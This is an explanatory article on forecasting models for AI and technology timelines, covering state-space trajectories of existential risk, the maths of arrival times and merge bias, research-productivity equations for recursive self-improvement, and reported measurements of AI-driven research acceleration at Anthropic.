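# Converting technological trajectories into calendar time: speed, sudden insights and timeline models

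## The state space model and why its paths carry no dates

A technological trajectory is the path that a technology, or a whole civilisation, follows through a series of possible positions, each nearer to some outcomes and further from others. The path gives the order of these positions but not their dates. To forecast an arrival time, the date on which the path first reaches a stated threshold, a forecaster has to add an estimate of speed. A timeline model is any explicit procedure that produces a probability distribution over arrival times. Much work on these models concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do all the intellectual tasks a human can. Two people may agree on every step between today's systems and AGI and still have reason to plan differently if one expects the steps to take five years and the other fifty.

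Kristoffersson and Shovelain (2020) made this separation of path and date explicit in *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*. They posted the model that February as part of the work of Convergence Analysis, a group that studies strategy for existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin. They complained that people in the field used its key concepts too informally to see where they disagreed.

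### Positions, paths and end points

A state space is the set of all positions a system can occupy. In Kristoffersson and Shovelain's example, the horizontal coordinate is the world's distance from an "unfriendly" AI, one whose values people would not favour, and the vertical coordinate is its distance from a "friendly" one. The world is somewhere in the upper right, some distance from both. As technology advances, the world moves towards one or both outcomes, and the line it traces is its trajectory. When either coordinate falls below zero, the world enters a stable future that it never leaves, which mathematicians call an absorbing state. The bad stable future is an existential catastrophe, and the good one is a society with enough wisdom and coordination to guarantee itself against existential risks and other dystopian outcomes, perhaps with the help of friendly AI.

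Both axes of the state space measure distance to an outcome, so the graph has no time axis, and a reader can only add time by attaching it to points along the line. When Seth Baum and colleagues drew long-term trajectories of civilisation in 2019, they plotted population against time.

Suppose two researchers agree on how far a certain safety programme would bend the path, but one thinks unfriendly AI is easy to build and the other thinks it is hard. The first will place the world's starting point closer to the bad outcome, so the path reaches that outcome before the programme has bent it much. The second will place it further away, where the programme may be enough to avoid the outcome. With the graph, they can see that they disagree about the starting point rather than the programme's effect.

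The assumption that crossing zero settles the outcome is strong, and Shovelain had made it before. In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, a June 2015 post, Gooen and Shovelain set two research thresholds, one for AGI and one for friendly AI, and assumed that whichever was reached first would determine what kind of AI the world got. A commenter called this the post's most controversial assumption, because people might have a long time to work with an AGI while it develops and make it friendly along the way. If so, reaching AGI is not an absorbing state, and the end point comes later.

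Nobody knows exactly where the world stands or how it is moving, so Kristoffersson and Shovelain replace the single point with a probability distribution over positions, and the single line with a distribution over paths. They start from the initial distribution and repeatedly apply a transition matrix, which gives, for each position, the probability that the world will be at any given position one step later. The result is roughly a random walk with a drift. The probability of each outcome is the share of paths that reach it. Changing the length of a step leaves that share the same but changes the dates. Forty steps take a little over three years if each step is a month, and forty years if each is a year. They would also like to model the shape and speed of paths with one joint distribution, since there is no reason to think the two are independent. For instance, a race between developers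 could both speed up movement along a path and turn it in a worse direction.

### Units of distance

Expressing a position in the state space numerically requires a unit of measurement. Kristoffersson and Shovelain list work hours, bits of information, computational time, actual time and "probabilistic distance" as options. They don't choose among them, though they grant that a full specification of the space requires a choice, and they suggest that several metrics together would support stronger assessments than any single one.

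They do not develop the candidates, but some consequences are easy to see. Work hours would measure the remaining research labour, and computational time the remaining computation. Bits of information would presumably measure how much the designers still have to find out, and probabilistic distance how unlikely the outcome still is. Actual time makes the conversion to dates trivial, because someone who can say that the world is eleven years from AGI has already made the forecast.

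For AI, forecasters have more concrete measures. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a method that is twice as efficient needs half the operations to reach the same effective compute. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test problems, often the percentage it solves. Forecasters can use these measures to track how far AI has come, but to calculate the distance remaining, they must first specify the level at which the outcome arrives.

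The choice of unit also affects how steady progress looks. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to work by Sevilla and colleagues cited in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). An outcome that needs 1,024 times today's compute is therefore ten doublings away, or five years if the trend holds. A forecaster who counts doublings sees a tenth of the distance covered every six months, while one who counts raw operations sees about half covered in the first four and a half years and the rest in the last six months. Both are describing the same path and would give the same date.

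Compute, time horizons and most benchmark scores track capability, but the vertical coordinate of the example, the distance to a safe outcome, has no comparable unit. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Kristoffersson and Shovelain suggest estimating the distance to AGI from the computing power it will need or from the rate at which insights arrive. They expect even this to be difficult, because nobody can sample finished AGIs or knows all the designs that might work.

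### Direction and speed

Equal distances in the state space can take different amounts of time to cross, and the world can travel the same trajectory quickly or slowly. Kristoffersson and Shovelain assume that speed depends mainly on the rate of technological development. They also expect the motion to be "sort of jumpy". If a few discrete insights drive a trajectory, the world jumps forward when somebody finds one and moves slowly in between.

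Averaging over uncertain outcomes can hide sudden jumps. If an insight that would move the world 30 units has a 10% chance of arriving this year, the expected movement is 3 units, but the world will move either 30 units or not at all. The difference is serious near an absorbing state. A reader of the post therefore proposed that, when the world is 10 units from unfriendly AI, funders should refuse money to any project with at least a 1% chance of moving it 10 units closer.

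The older model uses numbers to show how direction differs from speed. Gooen and Shovelain measure both distances in units of research, which they define loosely but treat as comparable. In one of their examples, the world needs 200 more units of general AI research to reach AGI and 2,000 more units of friendliness research to reach a friendly one. A straight path from there reaches the safe outcome first only if the world produces more than ten units of friendliness research for every unit of general research. By this test, a rat-simulation project that produces six does net harm, although most of its output is safety research. A world that ran only such projects would reach AGI with 800 units of friendliness research still to do.

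That test doesn't involve dates. To get one, suppose (the rates are invented) that the world produces 25 general and 200 friendliness units a year, and that AGI arrives after eight years with 400 friendliness units undone. Doubling both rates changes the speed but not the direction, so AGI arrives after four years with the same 400 units undone. Raising only the friendliness rate, to 300, changes the direction and, in this case, the date as well, because the safe outcome now comes first, in a little under seven years.

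Real interventions are harder to sort. Kristoffersson and Shovelain imagine a society that gives up generic AGI work and concentrates on friendly AI, so that its path becomes a straight line towards the good outcome. They say this works only if progress on the two axes can be decoupled. A commenter on the 2015 post, jessicat, had already given a reason to doubt that it can be. Safety research might reduce the problem of friendly AI to a problem in AGI, for example in reinforcement learning, in which case advances in general AI would help with both.

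Delay shows how the choice of axes matters. Gan models one AI lab over what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the takeoff period. A capability index runs from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the index passes one half only after month 15. In one of the policies he examines, the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the original capability path, reaching every milestone twelve months late. This changes only the dates if capability is the only axis, but with a second axis for safety knowledge it also changes the path's direction, because safety knowledge grows during the first year while capability stands still.

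### State risk and step risk

Dates matter largely because waiting and haste can both be harmful. The risks involved are usually divided into state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. According to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum discussion site, the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid collision, which, without any effort at deflection, is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Its clearest candidate for a step risk is AI.

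*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives rough estimates of the trade-off in delaying superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend, would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes come to roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds about 0.0001 of a point. If those were the only other risks, delay would greatly reduce the total risk. Delay increases the total risk if the other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented, such as engineered pathogens, add more than about a point a year. McAleese calls his inputs very uncertain, and the comparison depends heavily on the one-point figure, which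 is a guess.

How far speed enters can be written down exactly. With no safety research and no pauses, Gan gives the cumulative hazard over the takeoff period as

$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,t'(F)\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

where $F$ is capability, $h(F)$ the state hazard per month of operating a model at that level, $t'(F)$ the months spent per unit of capability there, and $k(F)$ the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. If every stretch of the path takes twice as long, the first integral doubles and the second stays where it was. Slowness by itself makes things worse in this formula, and it pays only if people use the extra months to make later models safer.

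In Gan's scenario, the cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.386, a 75% chance of catastrophe. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.018 for the waiting, but the safety research done in those months multiplies all later hazard by 0.356. The new total is about 0.51, or a 40% chance. Gan fitted his parameters to both percentages, which are judgements of the AI Futures Project, so the fall from 75% to 40% is an input to the model and not evidence for pausing. The hazard added by waiting depends on where along the path the lab pauses. State hazard is 0.00235 a month at the start and about 0.6 a month at the end of the full-speed run, some 250 times as much.

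Economists have used the same accounting to argue for speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) observe that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and they conclude that it typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. But they also note, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the rate more than doubles the danger. For example, if the monthly danger is proportional to the square of the rate, ten experiments at one a month add up to ten units of danger, while the same ten at two a month add up to twenty. Hurried transitions in which safety checks get skipped would plausibly behave like this, so their step risk would depend on how much calendar time they take.

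The best date also depends on which state risks one counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and counts ordinary death from disease and ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where waiting adds a small risk each day and operating carries a large risk all at once. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so an immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If safety can improve with time, some delay is often worthwhile, typically a single-digit number of years. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because little waiting is needed, and very slow progress does too because waiting barely reduces the risk. McAleese's comparison with natural extinction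 risks, which leaves out ordinary deaths, favours delay far more.

### Missing numbers

All of these comparisons need a speed, and the state space model does not supply one. Kristoffersson and Shovelain list expert surveys, trend extrapolation and simulation as tools for estimating the time until a technology arrives, and they mention a mathematical model of AI timelines that Convergence had, but they work through none of them. They also give no calibrated coordinates for the world's present position. They use "5 or 50 years, or more" before a stable future only to illustrate uncertainty. They call the model a work in progress and concede that it will do little good without calibration or more applied work. In the 2015 post, Gooen and Shovelain likewise define the years in which the two thresholds are met but leave estimating the inputs to later research.

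Convergence Analysis later put less weight on dates. Its *scenario planning for ai x risk* starts from the view that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, and recommends that strategists also test their plans against several possible futures.

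## Turning distance into duration

When the speed of progress is constant, the time to an outcome is the remaining distance divided by the speed, so 12 units at 2 units a year take six years. When the speed varies, a forecaster can cut the path into stretches short enough that the speed hardly changes within each one, divide the length of each stretch by its speed, and add up the results. As the stretches get shorter, the sum becomes an integral:

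$$T = \int_0^{d} \frac{ds}{v(s)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the outcome, $s$ the distance covered so far, $v(s)$ the speed at that point and $T$ the duration. The integral adds up $1/v$, the years needed per unit of distance. Gan's hazard formula contains the same quantity, expressed in months per unit of capability.

### Slow stretches

Suppose an outcome is ten units away, and the world covers the first nine at 3 units a year and the last at 0.1 units a year. The first nine take three years and the last takes ten, so the average speed is ten units in 13 years, or about 0.77 units a year. This is the harmonic mean of the speeds, weighted by distance. An arithmetic mean with the same weights gives (9 × 3 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 2.71 units a year, which implies arrival in only 3.7 years. This mean is too high because it gives the slow unit a weight of one tenth, its share of the distance, although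 that unit takes up more than three quarters of the time.

Doubling the speed over the nine fast units would save a year and a half, while doubling it over the slow one would save five years. Even if the nine fast units took no time, ten years would remain. So a forecaster who has measured recent speed accurately can still be badly wrong about the date if a slow stretch lies ahead. If the speed falls to zero anywhere on the path, the integral is infinite and the outcome never arrives.

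The formula assumes that speed depends on position. Speed can also depend on the date, for example because research budgets grow every year. The duration is then the $T$ at which the accumulated distance, $\int_0^T v(t)\,dt$, reaches $d$. If the speed is 1 unit per year today and rises steadily by 1 unit per year each year, the distance covered in $T$ years is $T + T^2/2$ units, so 12 units take four years, compared with twelve at today's speed.

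### Uncertain speed

Suppose now that the speed is constant but nobody knows what it is. The path is 12 units long, and the speed is equally likely to be 1 or 3 units a year. The duration is either 12 years or 4, with a mean of 8. Dividing the distance by the mean speed, 2 units a year, gives only 6. The same error occurs with any uncertain positive speed, because

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{v}\right] \ge \frac{1}{E[v]}$$

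where $E$ stands for the mean. The two sides are equal only if the speed is certain. The inequality holds because a slowdown adds more years than an equal speed-up removes. Starting from 2 units a year, losing one unit of speed adds six years to the journey, and gaining one removes two.

The error grows as the possible speeds move apart. Speeds of 0.5 and 3.5 also average 2, but they give durations of 24 and 3.4 years, with a mean of 13.7. Any chance that progress has stopped for good, however small, makes the mean duration infinite. The median is much less sensitive to extreme speeds. If speeds of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, the durations are 12, 6 and 4 years. Their mean is 7.3, but their median is 6, which equals the distance divided by the median speed.

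Uncertainty about distance alone has no such effect on the mean duration. If the speed is known to be 2 units a year and the distance is equally likely to be 6 or 18 units, the duration is 3 or 9 years, and the mean of 6 years equals the mean distance divided by the speed. But the mean rises if longer distances tend to go with slower speeds. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be near and quick to approach (6 units at 3 a year) or far and slow (18 units at 1 a year). The durations are then 2 and 18 years, with a mean of 10. If distance and speed were independent, the mean would be 8. This pattern is plausible for research problems, since a problem with more parts than expected may also have harder parts.

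A constant but unknown speed is different from one that fluctuates. If a coin toss each year determines whether the world moves 1 unit or 3, fast and slow years partly cancel out, and 12 units take a little over six years on average. If a single toss at the start fixes the speed permanently, the same distance takes either 12 years or four, for an average of eight.

### Random movement

The yearly coin toss is a simple random walk with drift, the kind of process that Shovelain and Kristoffersson used for movement through the state space. The standard continuous version has an average speed, or drift, of $\mu$ units a year and random variation around it with a variance of $\sigma^2$ per year. The time at which the walk first covers a distance $d$ has the density

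$$f(t) = \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}} \exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right)$$

with mean $d/\mu$ and variance $d\sigma^2/\mu^3$. This is the inverse Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian (normal) distribution describes where the walk will be at a given time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it will first reach a given place. A cosmology paper, *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), credits the result to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1915.

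If $d = 10$, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean arrival time is 10 years and the variance is 10 years squared, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 years. Giner and Smyth (2016) give formulas for the distribution's peak and cumulative probabilities in *statmod*, an article on software for this distribution. Here, the most likely arrival time is 8.6 years, the median is 9.5 years, and there is an 80% chance of arrival between 6.4 and 14.2 years. The probability of arrival is 1.7% within five years and 7.2% after more than 15 years, so arriving more than five years later than the mean is about four times as likely as arriving more than five years earlier.

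After exactly ten years, the walk has a 50% chance of being at or beyond the threshold. The chance that it has reached the threshold at some point by then is higher, at 56%, because some paths cross it and then move back. For an absorbing state, which can't be left once entered, the first crossing matters. A solar company that needs module prices to stay below some level would care more about where the walk is at a given time.

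This kind of randomness does not change the mean arrival time, $d/\mu$, but it widens the range of dates by an amount that depends heavily on the drift. Halving the drift in the example to 0.5 doubles the mean to 20 years and multiplies the variance by eight, giving a standard deviation of about 9 years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the costs of 53 technologies in this way. They worked with the logarithm of cost, so a halving is a distance of 0.693 from any starting cost. For solar modules they estimated a drift of 0.10 a year towards lower cost and a yearly standard deviation of 0.15. By the formulas above, the cost should take about seven years on average to halve, with a standard deviation of about four years. Transistor costs had a larger yearly standard deviation, 0.24, but the date of their next halving was easier to predict because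 their drift was far larger, 0.50. They should halve in about 1.4 years on average, with a standard deviation of about seven months.

These ranges are too narrow because the simple walk assumes that each year's surprise is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found that surprises in neighbouring years tend to be in the same direction, and that ignoring this understates the mean squared forecast error by about a factor of two. Doubling the variance for solar modules raises the standard deviation of the halving time to about five and a half years.

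Coal's inflation-adjusted price stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no detectable drift. For a walk without drift, the time to reach a threshold has an infinite mean and variance, as *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026) notes. The walk still reaches the threshold eventually. With $d = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, it has an even chance of doing so within about 220 years, but some paths take so much longer that the mean is infinite.

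In practice a forecaster faces both random movement and an uncertain drift, because the drift itself has to come from past data. Farmer and Lafond show how the two add up. If the forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the mean squared error in log cost is proportional to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

in the version without correlated surprises. The first term is the noise that will accumulate and the second is the error in the estimated drift. With five years of data and a horizon of 20 years, the terms are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the speed. With 33 years of data, which is what they had for solar modules, the second term falls to about 12.

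### Several requirements at once

The calculations so far have a single distance to cover. Many technologies need several things, and arrive only when the last is ready. Whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the function of an entire human brain, is one example. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumes that it needs enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The arrival time is the latest of the three:

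$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3)$$

A technology that depends on several requirements is complete only when the last one is ready, and the last tends to come later than a typical one. Suppose a technology has two independent requirements, each equally likely to be ready at any time in the next 20 years. Each takes ten years on average, but the later of the two takes 13.3 years on average. Each has a 50% chance of being ready within ten years, so the chance that both are is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With three requirements, the average time to completion rises to 15 years and the ten-year chance falls to 12.5%.

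Project managers call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), illustrates it with two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is only 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. The GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 activities and was already five days behind schedule. If each activity had had an independent 99% chance of being on time (an illustrative figure, not the GAO's), the delivery would have had only a 56% chance.

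Correlation between the requirements changes the answer. For two requirements, the later date is the average of the two dates plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(T_1, T_2) = \frac{T_1 + T_2}{2} + \frac{|T_1 - T_2|}{2}$$

In the example, the first part averages ten years whatever the correlation. If the two requirements are independent, the average gap between them is 6.7 years, and half of that accounts for the extra 3.3 years. If the same advance completes both, there is no gap and the mean is ten years. If one is late whenever the other is early, as might happen when they compete for the same researchers, the mean can be as high as 15 years.

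The result also depends on whether the technology needs both. If either is enough, the technology arrives when whichever is finished sooner is ready. If work on the second cannot begin until the first is finished, the total time is the sum of the two durations.

| Two items, each taking 0 to 20 years | Mean arrival (years) | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, independent | 6.7 | 75% |
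| Both needed, always ready together | 10 | 50% |
| Both needed, independent | 13.3 | 25% |
| Both needed, one late when the other is early | 15 | 0% |
| One after the other, independent | 20 | 12.5% |

In Sandberg's 100,000 simulated futures, computing power was the last requirement for emulation to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used an older set of data on computer performance, the shares were 32%, 51% and 17%. He calls the shares highly model-dependent. Which requirement comes last affects how much warning people would get. If it is computing power, researchers could already run emulations of small animals while they waited for bigger machines. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could suddenly make emulation possible after a long period of little apparent progress.

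In a review of timeline models, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, criticises Sandberg's model for treating the requirements as independent. They are not entirely independent, because scanning and neuroscience share a randomly chosen start date in the model, which makes them arrive closer together than they otherwise would. But Epoch AI also points out that better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience, and Sandberg lists this link as a possible improvement to the model. Including it would make neuroscience arrive earlier, as well as adding correlation.

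### The choice of unit

Changing the unit of distance does not change the duration. If the distance $s$ is replaced with a new measure $u = g(s)$, such as its logarithm, each short stretch becomes $g'(s)$ times as long and the speed on it becomes $g'(s)$ times as high. The factor cancels in the integral, so forecasters get the same date whether they count doublings of compute or raw operations.

Whether progress in solar modules seems to come early or late depends on the unit. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, so the price halved a little over eleven times. In dollars per watt, nearly all the progress seems to come early, because the first halving makes up about half of the total fall and the last one saves only 82 cents. In watts per dollar, the last halving of the price makes up about half of the total gain,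 so progress seems to accelerate sharply at the end. On a logarithmic scale, all the halvings are the same size.

Whether progress has sped up therefore depends partly on the choice of units. The world covers each stretch of its path only once, so a forecaster who says it moved faster over a later stretch than an earlier one needs a unit for comparing their lengths. Comparing two possible speeds over the same stretch doesn't require that choice. If a larger budget would let researchers cross a stretch in one year instead of two, they would move twice as fast whether progress is measured in dollars, logarithms or any other unit. This change in speed is real because they would reach the end a year earlier.

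Progress can also be steady relative to compute but uneven over time. Suppose a measure of AI ability rises by one point with every tenfold increase in training compute. If compute doubles every six months, each point takes about 20 months. If a chip shortage then slowed the doubling to once a year, the next point would take about 40 months. A graph of ability against compute would still be a straight line, but a graph of ability against time would become less steep when the slowdown began.

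The choice of unit affects a forecast when the forecaster assumes that speed will stay constant. Suppose a quantity has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 in successive years, and the outcome arrives when it reaches 16. If the quantity keeps doubling every year, the outcome is two years away. If it keeps growing by 2 a year, as it did last year, the outcome is six years away. The two forecasts rest on the same past data but on different assumptions about which unit the speed will be constant in.

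The units used to measure a technology's progress sometimes change in meaning over time. Farmer and Lafond call the search for "invariant units" a ubiquitous problem in forecasting technology. They consider electricity a favourable case because it has a price per kilowatt-hour, but even electricity has become cleaner and safer in ways that raised the cost of coal and nuclear power. Television sets are a harder case, because their quality has improved so much that the same price buys a very different product in different decades. If the price stays flat while the picture improves, a graph of prices shows no progress. AI benchmarks can mislead in a similar way, since a score cannot rise past 100% however much the models improve. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by specifying the product in advance, such as a screen of a stated size and sharpness, and recording when it first sells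 below a stated price.

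## What speeds progress up and slows it down

The speed of progress depends on how much research people do, what money and equipment they have, and how hard the next step is. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the training compute of AI models doubles about every six months, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. Together, the two trends have raised effective compute more than tenfold a year. AI companies achieved this growth by spending more on chips, electricity, salaries and experiments. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that this spending will keep rising each year.

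### The research equation

Economists describe the link between research and progress with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work of 1995, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In its standard form it is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of $A$, the level of the technology. For AI, $A$ can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given performance halves. $S$ is research input, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

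The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research at the same moment speeds up progress. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the input raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder as the technology advances. If $\beta$ is 1, the growth rate from a fixed research input halves each time $A$ doubles.

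When $\beta$ is positive, growth stays constant only if $S^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$. With $g_A$ and $g_S$ for the growth rates of technology and research input, that means

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_S$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. If it is 2, research input that grows by 10% a year sustains technological growth of 20% a year. If research input stops growing, progress continues but keeps slowing.

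Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, is the best-known case of steady progress that needs more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved steadily because the industry kept adding researchers. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by about 6.8% a year, or halved about every ten years, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and colleagues found that research effort also rose and productivity fell in a range of other industries, products and firms.

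Chip density grew by about 35% a year, with continuous compounding, and research input by about 7%, so the return to research, $\lambda/\beta$, was roughly 5. Each doubling of density took about 15% more research than the one before.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the commentator is not surprised that the next doubling takes far more people than the first. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it makes little difference to dates, because an industry still needs the larger staff to achieve its next doubling in two years.

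Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research in AI at about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff numbers at the leading companies and the supply of chips. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and companies froze their research inputs today, the next tripling of efficiency would take 1.8 years instead of one, and the one after that would take 5.5 years.

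Raising one input alone helps less than raising them all. If a company divides its budget well, the effect of a small increase in any input is proportional to that input's share of spending. If salaries are a third of the budget, adding 10% more researchers but no compute would raise research input by about 3%. Extra researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

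### When AI does the research

If AI systems do the research, $S$ rises with $A$. In the simplest case, $S$ is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and slows if it is less than 1.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years, which is what some economists mean by an intelligence explosion. With $\beta = 2$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an explosion, but in this model an explosion also requires a high enough return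 to research. The return to chip research was high enough, at about 5, but progress did not accelerate because denser chips did not increase the number of researchers in proportion.

The condition also assumes that compute, data and human judgement keep up. If training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, AI can reduce the total compute by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvement to cause "growth spurts" that later stall.

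MacAskill and Moorhouse think the feedback will be strong. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, and they calculate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Once the two totals are comparable, overall research effort would grow far faster than it does now. They expect more acceleration in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that steps may also come faster even as each needs more work than the last, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results.

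Nathan Lambert expects something closer to linear progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that as a developer puts more compute and AI agents on a problem, loss and repetition increase. This would appear as a low $\lambda$ in the research equation. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well thousands of copies of a model can divide up a research problem.

AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. With $C$ for the capability of AI models, it is

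$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\cdot \varepsilon_{S,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. $\varepsilon_{S,C}$ measures how much research input rises as AI becomes more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capability rises as algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if human labour and training compute don't grow. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

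One paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models gain about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. With a return to research of 1, the feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself if each extra point raises research input by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the productivity gain from AI that Anthropic's engineers reported rose from about nothing to a factor of four. That is a gain of 9% per point, compared with the 15% needed, and the paper considers the factor of four very likely too high.

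By this estimate the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the result is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement count. Using that figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on what the latest point adds. The researchers think that amount is rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

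### Measurements at Anthropic

According to an index Anthropic published, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of a fixed sequence of tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole sequence would go only 1.35 times as fast.

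METR tried to measure the speed of progress at Anthropic, which gave it internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, by this measure, the company made as much progress in a year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly through researchers using models as assistants.

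METR's overall range for the acceleration is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said that it is "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

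Speed can double even if the loop does not yet sustain itself. Anthropic was still adding people and chips, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating without such additions. Newer self-reports call their conclusion into question, though. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would exceed 15% per point if the newer model scored less than about five points above the older one. But reported productivity is a poor guide to research speed, since the 12-fold gain accompanied only a twofold gain on the index.

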